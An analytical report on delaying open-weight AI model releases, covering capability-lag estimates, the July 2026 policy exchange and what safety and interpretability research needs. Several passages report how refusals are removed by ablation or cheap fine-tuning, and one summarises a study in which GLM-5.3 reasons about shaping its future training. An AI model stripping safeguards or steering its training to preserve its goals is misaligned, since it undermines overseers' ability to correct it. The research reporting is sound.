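# The costs of delaying open-weight AI releases for research, competition and adopters

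## What a delayed open-weight release is, and the dispute over it

In an open-weight release, a developer publishes a trained AI model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its answers, so that anyone can download and run the model. In a delayed release, the developer first offers the model only as a service on its own computers. It publishes the weights after a waiting period if what the developer has learned by then suggests that publication is safe. Other proposals, such as the tiered scheme in *Beyond the Binary* (2026), would also make openness depend on demonstrated safety. Open-source advocates reply that waiting harms researchers, smaller competitors and the people who would have used the model.

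Open-weight models have become capable enough for the dispute over delaying their release to matter. The UK government's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models trail the best closed models by four to seven months in hacking ability (cited in Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). Outsiders can use closed models only through a service the developer controls.

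### What a holder of the weights can do

Customers can use Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, through an API, which lets their software send requests to a hosted model and receive answers, or they can download it. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, according to its download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. Moonshot had already launched the model when it put the weights online on 27 July 2026, a release it had promised earlier that month. The download is 1.56 terabytes, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026).

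Anyone can download K3's weights, but no home computer can hold a file that large in memory. The download page lists a Dell server with Nvidia's B300 chips as suitable hardware. Many users will instead rent the model from a firm that has downloaded the weights. On the day of the release, Willison counted seven such providers on one marketplace. Most charged the same as Moonshot, which was $3 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $15 per million of output.

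The most obvious advantage of holding the weights, compared with using an API, is privacy. A hospital can run K3 on its own servers without sending patient records to Moonshot or anyone else.

A holder of the weights can also study the model's internals. An API customer sees little more than the text that comes back, but a holder can record the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer) and its gradients (how a small change in each weight would alter the result). Researchers call this white-box access, and it has already led to findings that matter for safety. For example, researchers with access to the weights discovered that they could switch off a model's refusals by removing a single direction in its activations. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by the American developer Thinking Machines, lists this among several such results.

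Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data to change what it does. The difference between the two kinds of user is less clear here, because some companies sell fine-tuning as a hosted service. Thinking Machines, for example, runs Tinker, where customers supply their own data and training procedure while the weights stay on the company's machines. Only someone who holds the weights can fine-tune with nobody watching and take the resulting model elsewhere.

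Finally, a holder can keep the model unchanged, while a hosted model may change or vanish for reasons unrelated to its customers. Axios reported in *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) that US export controls forced Anthropic to take its Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks in the summer of 2026, after a dispute with the White House over a security vulnerability. Nobody could have taken a copy on a customer's own server offline this way.

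### Why publication is final

When a developer hosts a model, every request passes through its servers, where it can log and filter requests, close accounts, limit how quickly customers send requests, and fix a weakness for all users at once. Liu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that DeepSeek, another Chinese developer of open-weight models, acknowledges that its server-side guardrails are not included with the weights it releases.

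The refusals that developers train into the model itself remain when someone downloads it, but users can easily remove them. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, already hosts thousands of versions of advanced open models with the guardrails deliberately removed. Even if the developer publishes a safer version the following week, people who want the unsafe one will keep the copy they have.

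OpenAI told a US government agency in a comment that it had caught hostile groups using its models, including GPT-4, to help with cyberattacks, and had cut them off. It argued that if the weights had been published, the same groups could have run the model on their own hardware without any contact with the company. When OpenAI postponed its own open-weight model in July 2025 for more safety tests, its researcher Aidan Clark explained, "This one can't be deprecated" (The Decoder, *OpenAI delays release of open weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, 2025).

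Licences restore a little control. Moonshot's terms for K3 require any firm that sells hosted models and has revenue above $20 million over twelve months to sign a separate agreement before using K3 commercially. Such terms bind established companies but seem unlikely to deter criminals.

### How a delay differs from a ban, a test and permanent closure

Much of the public argument slides between a delay and other policies that have quite different costs.

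A ban forbids people to publish or use certain weights, with no set date or finding that would end it. Unlike a developer's decision to delay a release, it can also apply to models that are already public. In 2026 the ban under discussion was a possible American ban on Chinese open-weight models. Zhou (2026) notes in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that, as of October, the United States had not put the developers of these models on the Entity List, its register of foreign organisations under trade restrictions.

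Testing before release examines the model itself, and it need not delay the release if the developer plans for it. An executive order of June 2026 lets the US government access certain models in the 30 days before their release. The testing framework that the White House showed to companies in August is voluntary and applies to closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities. It excludes American open-weight models, at least at first, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). A waiting period instead provides evidence of what real customers do with a hosted model over months. A developer can test a model during a waiting period, and a worrying test result is an obvious reason to start one.

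Permanent closure means the weights are never released. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* points out that the leading American labs do not open even their older models, partly because they fear distillation, the practice of training a smaller model to imitate a stronger one. Outsiders cannot tell permanent closure from a delay without an end date until the weights appear, so the terms of a delay matter as much as its length. The institute proposes that labs seeking an antitrust exemption to cooperate on security should commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, each after an independent risk evaluation.

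DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 is harder to place. The company compares each new model with existing ones, separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It tests the model without service-level safeguards, since that is how downloaders could run it. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes three tiers:

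- A model below the strongest existing open-weight model in a risk area can go out.
- One that matches or exceeds that model needs further analysis, mitigation and approval.
- One at the global frontier stays unpublished unless documented evidence shows a sufficient margin below the company's red lines.

A model that fails may wait a month or for ever. There is a condition here but no clock.

### The case for waiting

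The argument for delay starts from the fact that a developer cannot reverse the release of a model's weights, but can still publish them later if it waits. If there is a fair chance that news in the coming months would change the decision, it makes sense to wait.

Thinking Machines makes the most persuasive version of the case for delay, partly because it publishes weights itself and calls safe open models public goods. It concedes that laboratory tests are an imperfect proxy for what a model can do in the world. Monitored public use shows how people misuse the model while the provider can still step in. The waiting period also gives defenders a head start. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser. Anthropic gave a small group of trusted organisations early access so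 that they could prepare. An attacker who gets an equally good model after defenders have fixed such vulnerabilities will find fewer to exploit, so the same weights can be less dangerous in six months than they are today.

This seems right for software, but only to the extent that people install the patches. It applies less well to biology, where preparing a defence may take years. The same reasoning would then support a very long wait or no release, and a few months of hosting would resolve little.

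The case for delay also weakens when equally capable weights are already public, because a release then adds little risk. Thinking Machines relied on this argument when it published its own models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. Four outside organisations tested Inkling, and the company fine-tuned variants of both models to comply with harmful requests. Neither exercise revealed a material risk beyond those posed by existing open models. The company admits it has not worked out what evidence should move a model from one stage of access to the next, which leaves a large gap for anyone who wants to apply the scheme. It also runs Tinker, the kind of hosted service that its middle stage would need.

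### What critics say waiting costs

The claimed loss to research is the loss of white-box access. If only the developer has the weights, only the developer and its chosen partners can study the model's internals or modify it freely. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, as saying that losing access to the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research."

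The competition argument is that published weights let many firms sell the same model and let newcomers build on it without paying to train one from scratch. The Manhattan Institute expects competition among hosts to push prices down towards the cost of computing. Most hosts matched Moonshot's price on K3's first day, which is weak evidence either way. According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that open models only partly address the concentration of economic power, because training and running them still takes computing power.

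Adopters lose a cheaper model that they can adapt and that no supplier can withdraw. A November report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) is hostile to Chinese models, but it found that American firms were turning to them because of their cost, customisation and near-frontier performance. The June newsletter essay *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* argues that restrictions imposed that month by Anthropic and the US government were pushing businesses and countries to look for AI that nobody else could switch off. This worry is greater for poorer countries, which have fewer alternatives.

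Most of these arguments developed in response to bans. A delay removes some months of each benefit, and the value of those months is a separate question from the value of open weights.

### The July 2026 exchange

The fullest recent statements of the two positions came within one long weekend. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, K3 had rattled Silicon Valley on its debut by coming near the American frontier at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration was weighing action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese labs.

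On 24 July a group of companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). The number of signatories reached 235, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The signatories argue that open weights spread access to AI, create competition among chipmakers and cloud firms as well as model developers, and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They concede that developers cannot control weights after release, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they think prohibition is the wrong response. They say that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models, and that outside researchers can find and fix weaknesses that a closed company might miss.

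The signatories base this last point on the track record of open-source software. The comparison is imperfect. When an outsider finds a bug in shared code, everyone who updates gets the fix, and most users want it, but a hostile user who has a model's weights does not want to update them.

Anthropic did not sign. In the company's reply three days later, Amodei writes that it has never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He accepts much of what the signatories say about access, competition and customer control. He asks instead for tighter limits on chip sales to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory pre-release safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

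He doubts that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. In biology, for example, he argues that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while countermeasures take years even in the best case. He wants testing to decide such questions. Neither side offers measurements, and the balance probably differs between software and biology.

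Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Amodei acknowledges that a ban on Chinese models would shield American AI companies from competition, but denies that this was ever his aim. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused the company of using safety to protect its business. Even mandatory testing, which is much milder than a ban, is easier for a rich lab to absorb than for a small open-source team, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya notes in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*. Amodei does speak favourably of exempting less capable models built by startups and universities.

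Among the signatories, Nvidia sells chips that run open models, and Microsoft, Amazon, Together AI and Fireworks AI offer such models to their customers. Google and OpenAI, by contrast, depend on closed models, and both signed late after first abstaining. OpenAI had also been warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models.

Neither document proposes a fixed waiting period. The letter's signatories oppose "premature restrictions" but do not say when a restriction would be timely. Amodei wants tests before release, but he does not say that a developer should host a model first, or for how long. The two texts are about bans and testing, so citing the letter against a six-month wait, or Anthropic's reply in favour of one, goes beyond what either text covers.

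## Establishing what a delay changes

Suppose a developer has a new model ready and plans to host it for six months before publishing the weights. The drawbacks of that delay and the protection it provides both depend mostly on which other models people could download in the meantime.

If an equally capable open-weight model is already public, a delay changes little, because most adopters and attackers can use that model instead. If no such model exists, both groups go without something they cannot get elsewhere. What adopters lose from a delay and the protection it provides therefore tend to rise and fall together, so a claim that a delay is highly protective but takes almost nothing from adopters needs an explanation.

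Policy writers use the term marginal risk for the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. For example, *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes an October 2026 experiment with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). GLM-5.3 used security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users to build working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Delaying another model that could do this at the same cost would not take the ability away from anyone, but releasing a model that could do it for $10 would add risk.

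The exceptions are models that are ahead of the public ones in some respects and level with them in others. A model that is far better than anything public at hacking, but only slightly better at customer support, is a good candidate for a delay, and the reverse case is a poor one. So an assessor has to compare the new model with the public ones on both the tasks adopters want it for and the harms that worry the developer.

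### How far open models trail in hacking

The open-weight lag is the number of months by which the best open-weight model trails the best closed model on a given measure. It roughly indicates how long a closed model's abilities remain unavailable in open-weight form.

The estimate of four to seven months for hacking comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute tested two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and looked for closed models that had performed about as well.

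The evaluation began with 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering, web exploitation and cryptography. A technical person with little security experience could do eighteen of them, while eight typically need an expert with ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released that February. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

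AISI also tested the models on simulated company networks. One of these, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and requires a chain of 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not at the frontier in hacking. AISI's internal tests had found a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed.

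AISI gives less weight to the network results because it has few such networks. The networks also lack active defenders, and a model that stalls may be bad at hacking or just bad at long tasks. AISI did little to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimates them slightly.

The biggest limit is that GLM-5.2 had caught up only with closed models from February and earlier. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI did not predict whether open models would make similar jumps.

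Open-weight models still trail the strongest closed American models at hacking, although *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that they had closed the gap. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American ones. AISI and CAISI then tested Kimi K3 together, and The Decoder reported the results in *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. On 41 vulnerabilities in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, K3 never reached the most severe level of exploit, which gives an attacker full control. The leading American models reached it on 20. On The Last Ones, K3 completed an average of 17 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the American leaders, though it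 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

By September, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American frontier developer had reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged five months earlier to be too dangerous for general release. In October, Epoch AI estimated the lag in hacking at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. The estimate used Epoch's index of about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model constructs exploits.

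The committee's chairman and his co-author conclude that it is no longer safe to assume Chinese models are six months behind in cybersecurity. A month earlier, Epoch had estimated the gap at six to seven months. The tests differ, so it is hard to tell whether the gap is growing or shrinking, but five to seven months seems a reasonable estimate to plan around for hacking. A developer that delays a frontier model for a year because of hacking risks should expect someone else to release a model with similar abilities well before the year is up.

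### How far they trail in general ability

In Epoch AI's most detailed estimate for general ability, the best open-weight model lagged the best model of any kind by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date.

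"Not significantly better" is a standard generous to open models. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark data, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. When Epoch required the open model's actual score to be higher, the average gap grew to six months.

Epoch also measured the gap in points and found that the best open model was 8 points behind on an average day (90% confidence interval 7 to 11). Epoch likens this to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. So the same data can yield a lag of four months (the figure most favorable to open models), six months or more than eight, depending on how one converts points into time.

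An earlier Epoch estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated four to eight months, based on other organisations' data.

### Why the estimates disagree

Estimates of the lag differ partly because open models have caught up in some skills and not in others. Doubleword's *Prediction*, a company blog post, tracked the lag on 18 benchmark datasets. It fell from 15 months to one or two in coding but grew moderately on most of the other datasets, and the average stayed just under five months. Epoch found a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test in which models interpret photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

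K3 may be much further behind the frontier in hacking than in general work partly because of how it was trained. The Decoder suggests that it learned largely from the answers of Anthropic's Claude models, as a White House adviser has alleged. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so K3's training data would lack answers to them. The allegation remains unproven, but if it is true, the lag in hacking depends partly on how well closed developers guard their services.

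Other differences come from how the lag is measured. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. Epoch also leaves out closed models without enough public scores, and the leading labs do not always release their best systems. These factors make its estimate of the lag too short. The unreleased systems matter for predicting what attackers will be able to download next year, but much less to a business choosing a model today, since it cannot buy them.

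A lag measures how long ago a closed model reached the level that an open model has now matched. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) found that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, a level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. By then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, was at 60. The 3.4-month lag is only a rough guide to how long open models will take to reach that score.

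For many adopters, whether a model is good enough matters more than how close it is to the frontier. RedMonk, a firm of industry analysts, argues this in *How to Think About Open Weight Models*. In its view, closed models became far more useful in November 2025, and open models reached that level in April or July 2026, depending on the definition. If that is right, adopters whose work needs no more than the November level lose little when a developer delays a better model, while those with harder tasks lose more.

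### Delaying a single model

If a developer delays a model by *d* months, and another developer will publish equally good weights *s* months from now, the delay shortens the model's time as the best open option by the smaller of *d* and *s*. Once the rival's weights are out, further delay does adopters little harm and provides little protection.

In the summer of 2026, *s* was short. GLM-5.2 took the lead among open models in June. Moonshot began hosting K3 on 16 July, according to the investor Tunguz (2026), and published the weights on 27 July, so GLM-5.2 was the best model anyone could download for only about six weeks. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 51 for GLM-5.2. Three days after K3's hosted launch, Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max and promised to publish its weights too.

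If Moonshot had held back K3's weights until late October, people who needed to run a model themselves would at first have had to use GLM-5.2, which was six points lower. But Zhipu's newer model had overtaken K3 in hacking by September, so the delay would have protected against that risk for about two months at most. Adopters would also have had new options by the autumn, though not always on acceptable terms. RedMonk notes that Alibaba put the largest Qwen 3.8 model under a commercially restrictive licence. That model is not a substitute for firms that cannot accept the licence.

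The calculation is different for a frontier model. If Anthropic or OpenAI published the weights of its best model, the lag estimates suggest that it would stay ahead of other open models for perhaps four to seven months. A six-month delay would use up most of that lead. It would also keep the new abilities from attackers for most of the time before other open models caught up.

The delay should also be measured from the date when the developer would otherwise have published the weights. RedMonk finds that Chinese developers typically publish weights 10 to 14 days after a model's launch, while American developers often take a hundred days or more, if they publish at all. It thinks most such delays are now commercial. A required wait of 90 days after launch would therefore not affect the release date of an American model that was going to take 100 days anyway, but it would delay a typical Chinese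 model by about eleven weeks.

### A rule that covers every developer

If every developer has to wait, a rival's model no longer cuts the delay short. Under a three-month rule that starts in January, the model that would have appeared in January appears in April, February's appears in May, and so on. After the initial gap, new weights arrive as often as before, but each model is three months older when people can first download it. For as long as the rule lasts, a delay of *d* months turns a lag of *L* months into *L* + *d*.

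Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score on its index had been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, three months of progress is 3.5 points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 in Epoch's data. A three-month delay would widen the gap between the best open model and the frontier from 8 points to about 11.5. A six-month delay would add 7 points, nearly doubling the current gap.

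This calculation assumes that open models improve about as fast as the frontier, and they seem to. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 146.5 in December 2025 and Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 the following April, a rate of about 13 points a year. These scores are uncertain (the interval for K2.6 runs from 148 to 159), so a 3.5-point difference between any two models would be hard to detect. A permanent shift of that size in the whole series is still substantial, and if progress speeds up, a three-month delay will set open models back by more points.

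The actual loss from a delay could be higher or lower than the formula's estimate. Open developers learn from one another's weights, so if they all get those weights three months late, their own next models may be delayed too. But the models remain available as hosted services during the wait, so people who only need answers and don't mind sending their data to the developer lose very little.

The protection from a standing rule is just as lasting, because the rule would lengthen the lag for every new model. AISI describes this lag as preparation time for defenders. A developer that delays one model on its own cannot offer lasting protection, since a rival can end it at any time by releasing a similar model.

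### When only some developers have to wait

No government can bind every developer. A rule in the United States would apply to American companies, but their users could download a Chinese model instead. Those users would lose whatever advantage the delayed model has over the best undelayed one, and they would have the trouble of switching. An attacker faces much the same choice. If the Chinese model is already better, an American delay changes almost nothing for users or attackers and mainly hurts the American developer.

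Two Republican committee chairmen in the House of Representatives, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on 20 November 2026 that suggests things are close to this point. Their staff spent seven months examining three American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) gives the report's main figures. Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading site for open models. The best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones, in the most recent independent ranking the committees reviewed.

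Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) quotes Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, calling Qwen "fast and cheap." Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model, Composer 2, on one of Moonshot's Kimi models. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model.

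DoorDash told US lawmakers that it had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families, spending at least $5,000 on computing and running costs for each. Neither DoorDash nor Airbnb had paid a Chinese developer anything, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Payments to developers are therefore a poor measure of how widely these models are used, and a regulator would struggle to find out how many users had switched to foreign models because of a delay.

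The chairmen fear a repeat of what happened with Huawei and ZTE, whose cheap network equipment spread through rural America until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The evidence from DoorDash only partly supports the comparison. The company estimated that replacing one model, which sits inside a larger system, could take up to six months, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. If most users are like DoorDash, a short delay to American releases would send some to Chinese models, and many could come back afterwards. Those who had built a product around the Chinese model, as Anysphere did, would find it harder to switch back.

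RedMonk cites an estimate that Chinese open models went from 4.5% of business use on the marketplace OpenRouter in early 2025 to 63% by the summer of 2026. Over the same period, American developers were slower to publish weights or did not publish them at all. The Chinese models were also the strongest open ones available, and this alone could account for most of the shift. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) does not show that delays caused the adoption of Chinese models, which the chairmen attribute to the models' appeal. The chairmen also set out to learn whether American firms must choose between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones.

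A delay can also reduce safety if it diverts users to Chinese models. The chairmen cite an assessment in which testers cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest model from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. They also cite researchers who found that some Chinese models write less secure code when a request mentions politically sensitive topics. An American rule that pushed ordinary businesses towards these models would expose those businesses to such flaws without hindering attackers.

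*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairmen's 12 recommendations include an American open-weight initiative and a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. None of the 12 is a waiting period for American weights. The bar would stop some of the diversion to Chinese models, but the firms it covered would then feel the full effect of any American delay, because they could no longer use a Chinese model instead.

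All of this assumes that Chinese developers keep publishing quickly, and they may not. According to the chairmen's note, Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, and DeepSeek's December policy allows it to keep a frontier model's weights private. If DeepSeek and the other large Chinese developers withheld their weights, American users would have fewer alternatives, and the harms and benefits of a delay that bound only American companies would approach those of one that bound everyone.

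## Estimating the loss to safety and interpretability research

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations, and most of it can't begin on a new model until the developer releases the weights. Researchers can test the model's behaviour, such as whether it deceives its users, as soon as the developer puts it online. The loss from a delay therefore depends mainly on how many projects need the weights and whether they could use an older open model instead.

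*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and colleagues, argues that auditors who can only send prompts and read answers will miss problems that auditors with white-box access could find. That is a good reason to want the weights for an audit, but plenty of safety research needs less access.

### What each kind of research needs

Behavioural tests need the least access, and an API is enough for them. A researcher repeatedly puts the model in a situation, such as a simulated office where it could cheat on a task, and examines what it does.

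*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that Z.ai's open-weight model occasionally reasons, without prompting, about how its actions will shape future models. For example, it may consider that training could reinforce a bad action and make similar ones more likely later. A model with bad goals could use such reasoning to preserve them by behaving well during training, although in the paper's examples GLM-5.3 seemed to think it was protecting goals its developer wanted. Højmark and Newman, who work at the safety lab Apollo Research, noticed this reasoning while reading transcripts of standard behavioural tests. An API customer could do the same, provided the host shows the model's reasoning as well as its final answer.

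According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai withheld GLM-5.3's weights for only about two weeks after launch because of the model's hacking ability. It published them on 28 August 2026. CAISI's assessment of the model followed 20 days later, Anthropic's (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*) after 32 days, and Apollo's post after 48. The two-week delay probably did no harm to Apollo's study.

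Some APIs return the probability the model gave to each word and to the most likely alternatives, while others return only text. Researchers can use these probabilities to measure how strongly a model leans towards an answer, then delete sentences from the prompt to see which ones mattered. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, did this with two GPT models and a Gemini model. They had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families, which don't give users probabilities. A delay of a given length in releasing weights therefore sets researchers back less if the model's API returns probabilities in the meantime than if it returns only text.

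Fine-tuning studies change a model to see how its behaviour changes. A researcher might train it on a narrow set of bad examples to see whether the bad behaviour spreads, or remove its refusals to measure the most help a criminal could get from it. A hosted fine-tuning service is enough for many of these studies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) lists experiments in which further training brought out harmful behaviour, and notes that several of them used fine-tuning APIs. Thinking Machines believes services like its own Tinker keep most of the benefits of openness. But a host that watches for misuse may well block the harmful training that a safety researcher wants to study.

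Researchers who study a model's internals need its weights, or an arrangement in which the developer runs their code on them. The simplest method is to record activations and train a probe, a small classifier that predicts something from them, such as whether a candidate answer is correct. A more ambitious method is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few features drawn from a very large set, in the hope that people can recognise what each feature stands for. Training one takes a huge number of activations from the model.

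Steering changes a model's activations while it runs. A researcher might average the activations for honest answers and for dishonest ones, subtract one average from the other, and add the difference (a steering vector) to the activations as the model writes. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes how early successes with traits like honesty raised hopes for this method, but later work found it unreliable. Gradient analysis works backwards from an answer to calculate which inputs or weights affected it most.

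White-box access does not guarantee a correct explanation of a model's behaviour. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that infinitely many steering vectors can have the same effect on what a model does. A researcher who finds a vector that makes a model more honest has a useful tool, but hasn't shown that the model represents honesty that way. Counting every postponed white-box project as a postponed solution to a safety problem would therefore overstate the loss.

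Researchers need a fixed copy of the model to replicate a result exactly, and API customers don't have one. Once the delayed weights are out, researchers can recheck results from the waiting period only if the developer has published the version it was hosting at the time.

Some questions can't be answered from the weights alone, so delaying their release does little to hold back research on them. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), the institute's director, James Landay, argues that without the training data nobody can study how that data shapes a model's cultural assumptions, or audit how fairly it represents different populations. Højmark and Newman want researchers to look for the reasoning they found throughout training, but published weights normally come only from the end of it.

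### How quickly researchers use new weights

Several white-box papers from 2026 rely on models that were already years old. Because researchers don't take up every new model immediately, they may lose less than a month of work for each month of delay.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (April 2026) tests how well steering works across five sizes of Pythia, a family of models that the research group EleutherAI published in 2023. In June, Chlenski and colleagues published a study of the internals of small Qwen and Llama models from 2024. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, November 2026) used eleven models from five families, none newer than September 2024. The newest weights were therefore about 21 months old when Chlenski's paper came out and 26 months old when Armstrong's did. It is hard to believe that either paper would have been much worse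 if all those models had come out three months later.

Some research follows a model's release more quickly. DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, and Casper and colleagues credit that release with enabling independent safety research on a model near the frontier. They cite two examples, both from the same year.

A handful of papers cannot establish a typical gap. The authors may also have chosen old models because they were small enough to run or had already been studied. Still, an assessor should check how soon researchers used the developer's previous open model before assuming they are waiting for the next one.

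Armstrong and colleagues also provide evidence about how fast researchers could catch up once a delay ends. They built interpretability tools on one model and tried to transfer them to another. One tool was a direction in the activations that separates correct answers from incorrect ones, which they found using 50 labelled questions. To transfer it, they ran the same unlabelled prompts through both models and fitted a linear map from the first model's activations to the second's. They did this for all 110 ordered pairs of the eleven models.

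The result depended on which prompts were used to fit the map. With a map fitted on 5,400 ordinary questions, the borrowed tool gave only 16% of the accuracy gain of a tool built on the second model itself on ARC-Challenge, a test of science questions, and 77% on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. Adding unlabelled prompts in the same format as the test raised these figures to 88% and 98%. Control directions left accuracy at or below chance. A second tool, which detects whether a review is positive, did as well as a version built on the second model once the prompts used to fit the map included some reviews.

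So a team can spend the waiting period building its tools on an older open model, then transfer them to the new one without relabelling everything. The team can't make the transfer while the new model is available only through an API, because fitting the map between the two models requires activations from both.

### What happened after Meta released LLaMA

In *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025), Habibi, an economist at Bocconi University, tried to measure how much research activity an open release generates. Meta announced its language model LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and offered it to researchers. Habibi counted weekly contributions on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. Contributions are mostly code changes but include reviews and bug reports.

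He followed about 6,400 people who had contributed to the code behind papers on large language models, excluding Meta's staff. His comparison group was about 4,800 contributors to 20 major projects not directly related to AI. He measured each person's activity against their own average before the release, then compared how the two groups changed over 21 weeks.

The language-model researchers' activity fell in the week after the release, perhaps because they were trying out the new model. It then climbed for several weeks and levelled off. In Habibi's main estimate, LLaMA raised their contributions by 120%, though his estimates range from 40% to 140% depending on the method and the period. The increase was larger for academics (135%) than for industry researchers (89%). When he counted only code changes in public projects, the increase was 37% overall, with no clear increase for industry.

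These percentages make the change in people's working weeks sound larger than it was. The main estimate averages each person's percentage change, so someone who goes from one contribution a week to three counts as much as someone who goes from 20 to 60. The increase was about 0.8 contributions per person per week.

It is also unclear how much of the increase LLaMA caused. Habibi acknowledges that he has no data on who used the model, and that language-model research was booming at the time. His comparison group does not control for that boom, which would raise activity among language-model researchers but not among contributors to unrelated software. To check whether GPT-4 could explain the result, he looked only at the days before its launch on 14 March and still found an increase, though a smaller one. The researchers' activity had also been rising before LLaMA appeared, but allowing for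 a steady trend did not shrink the estimate.

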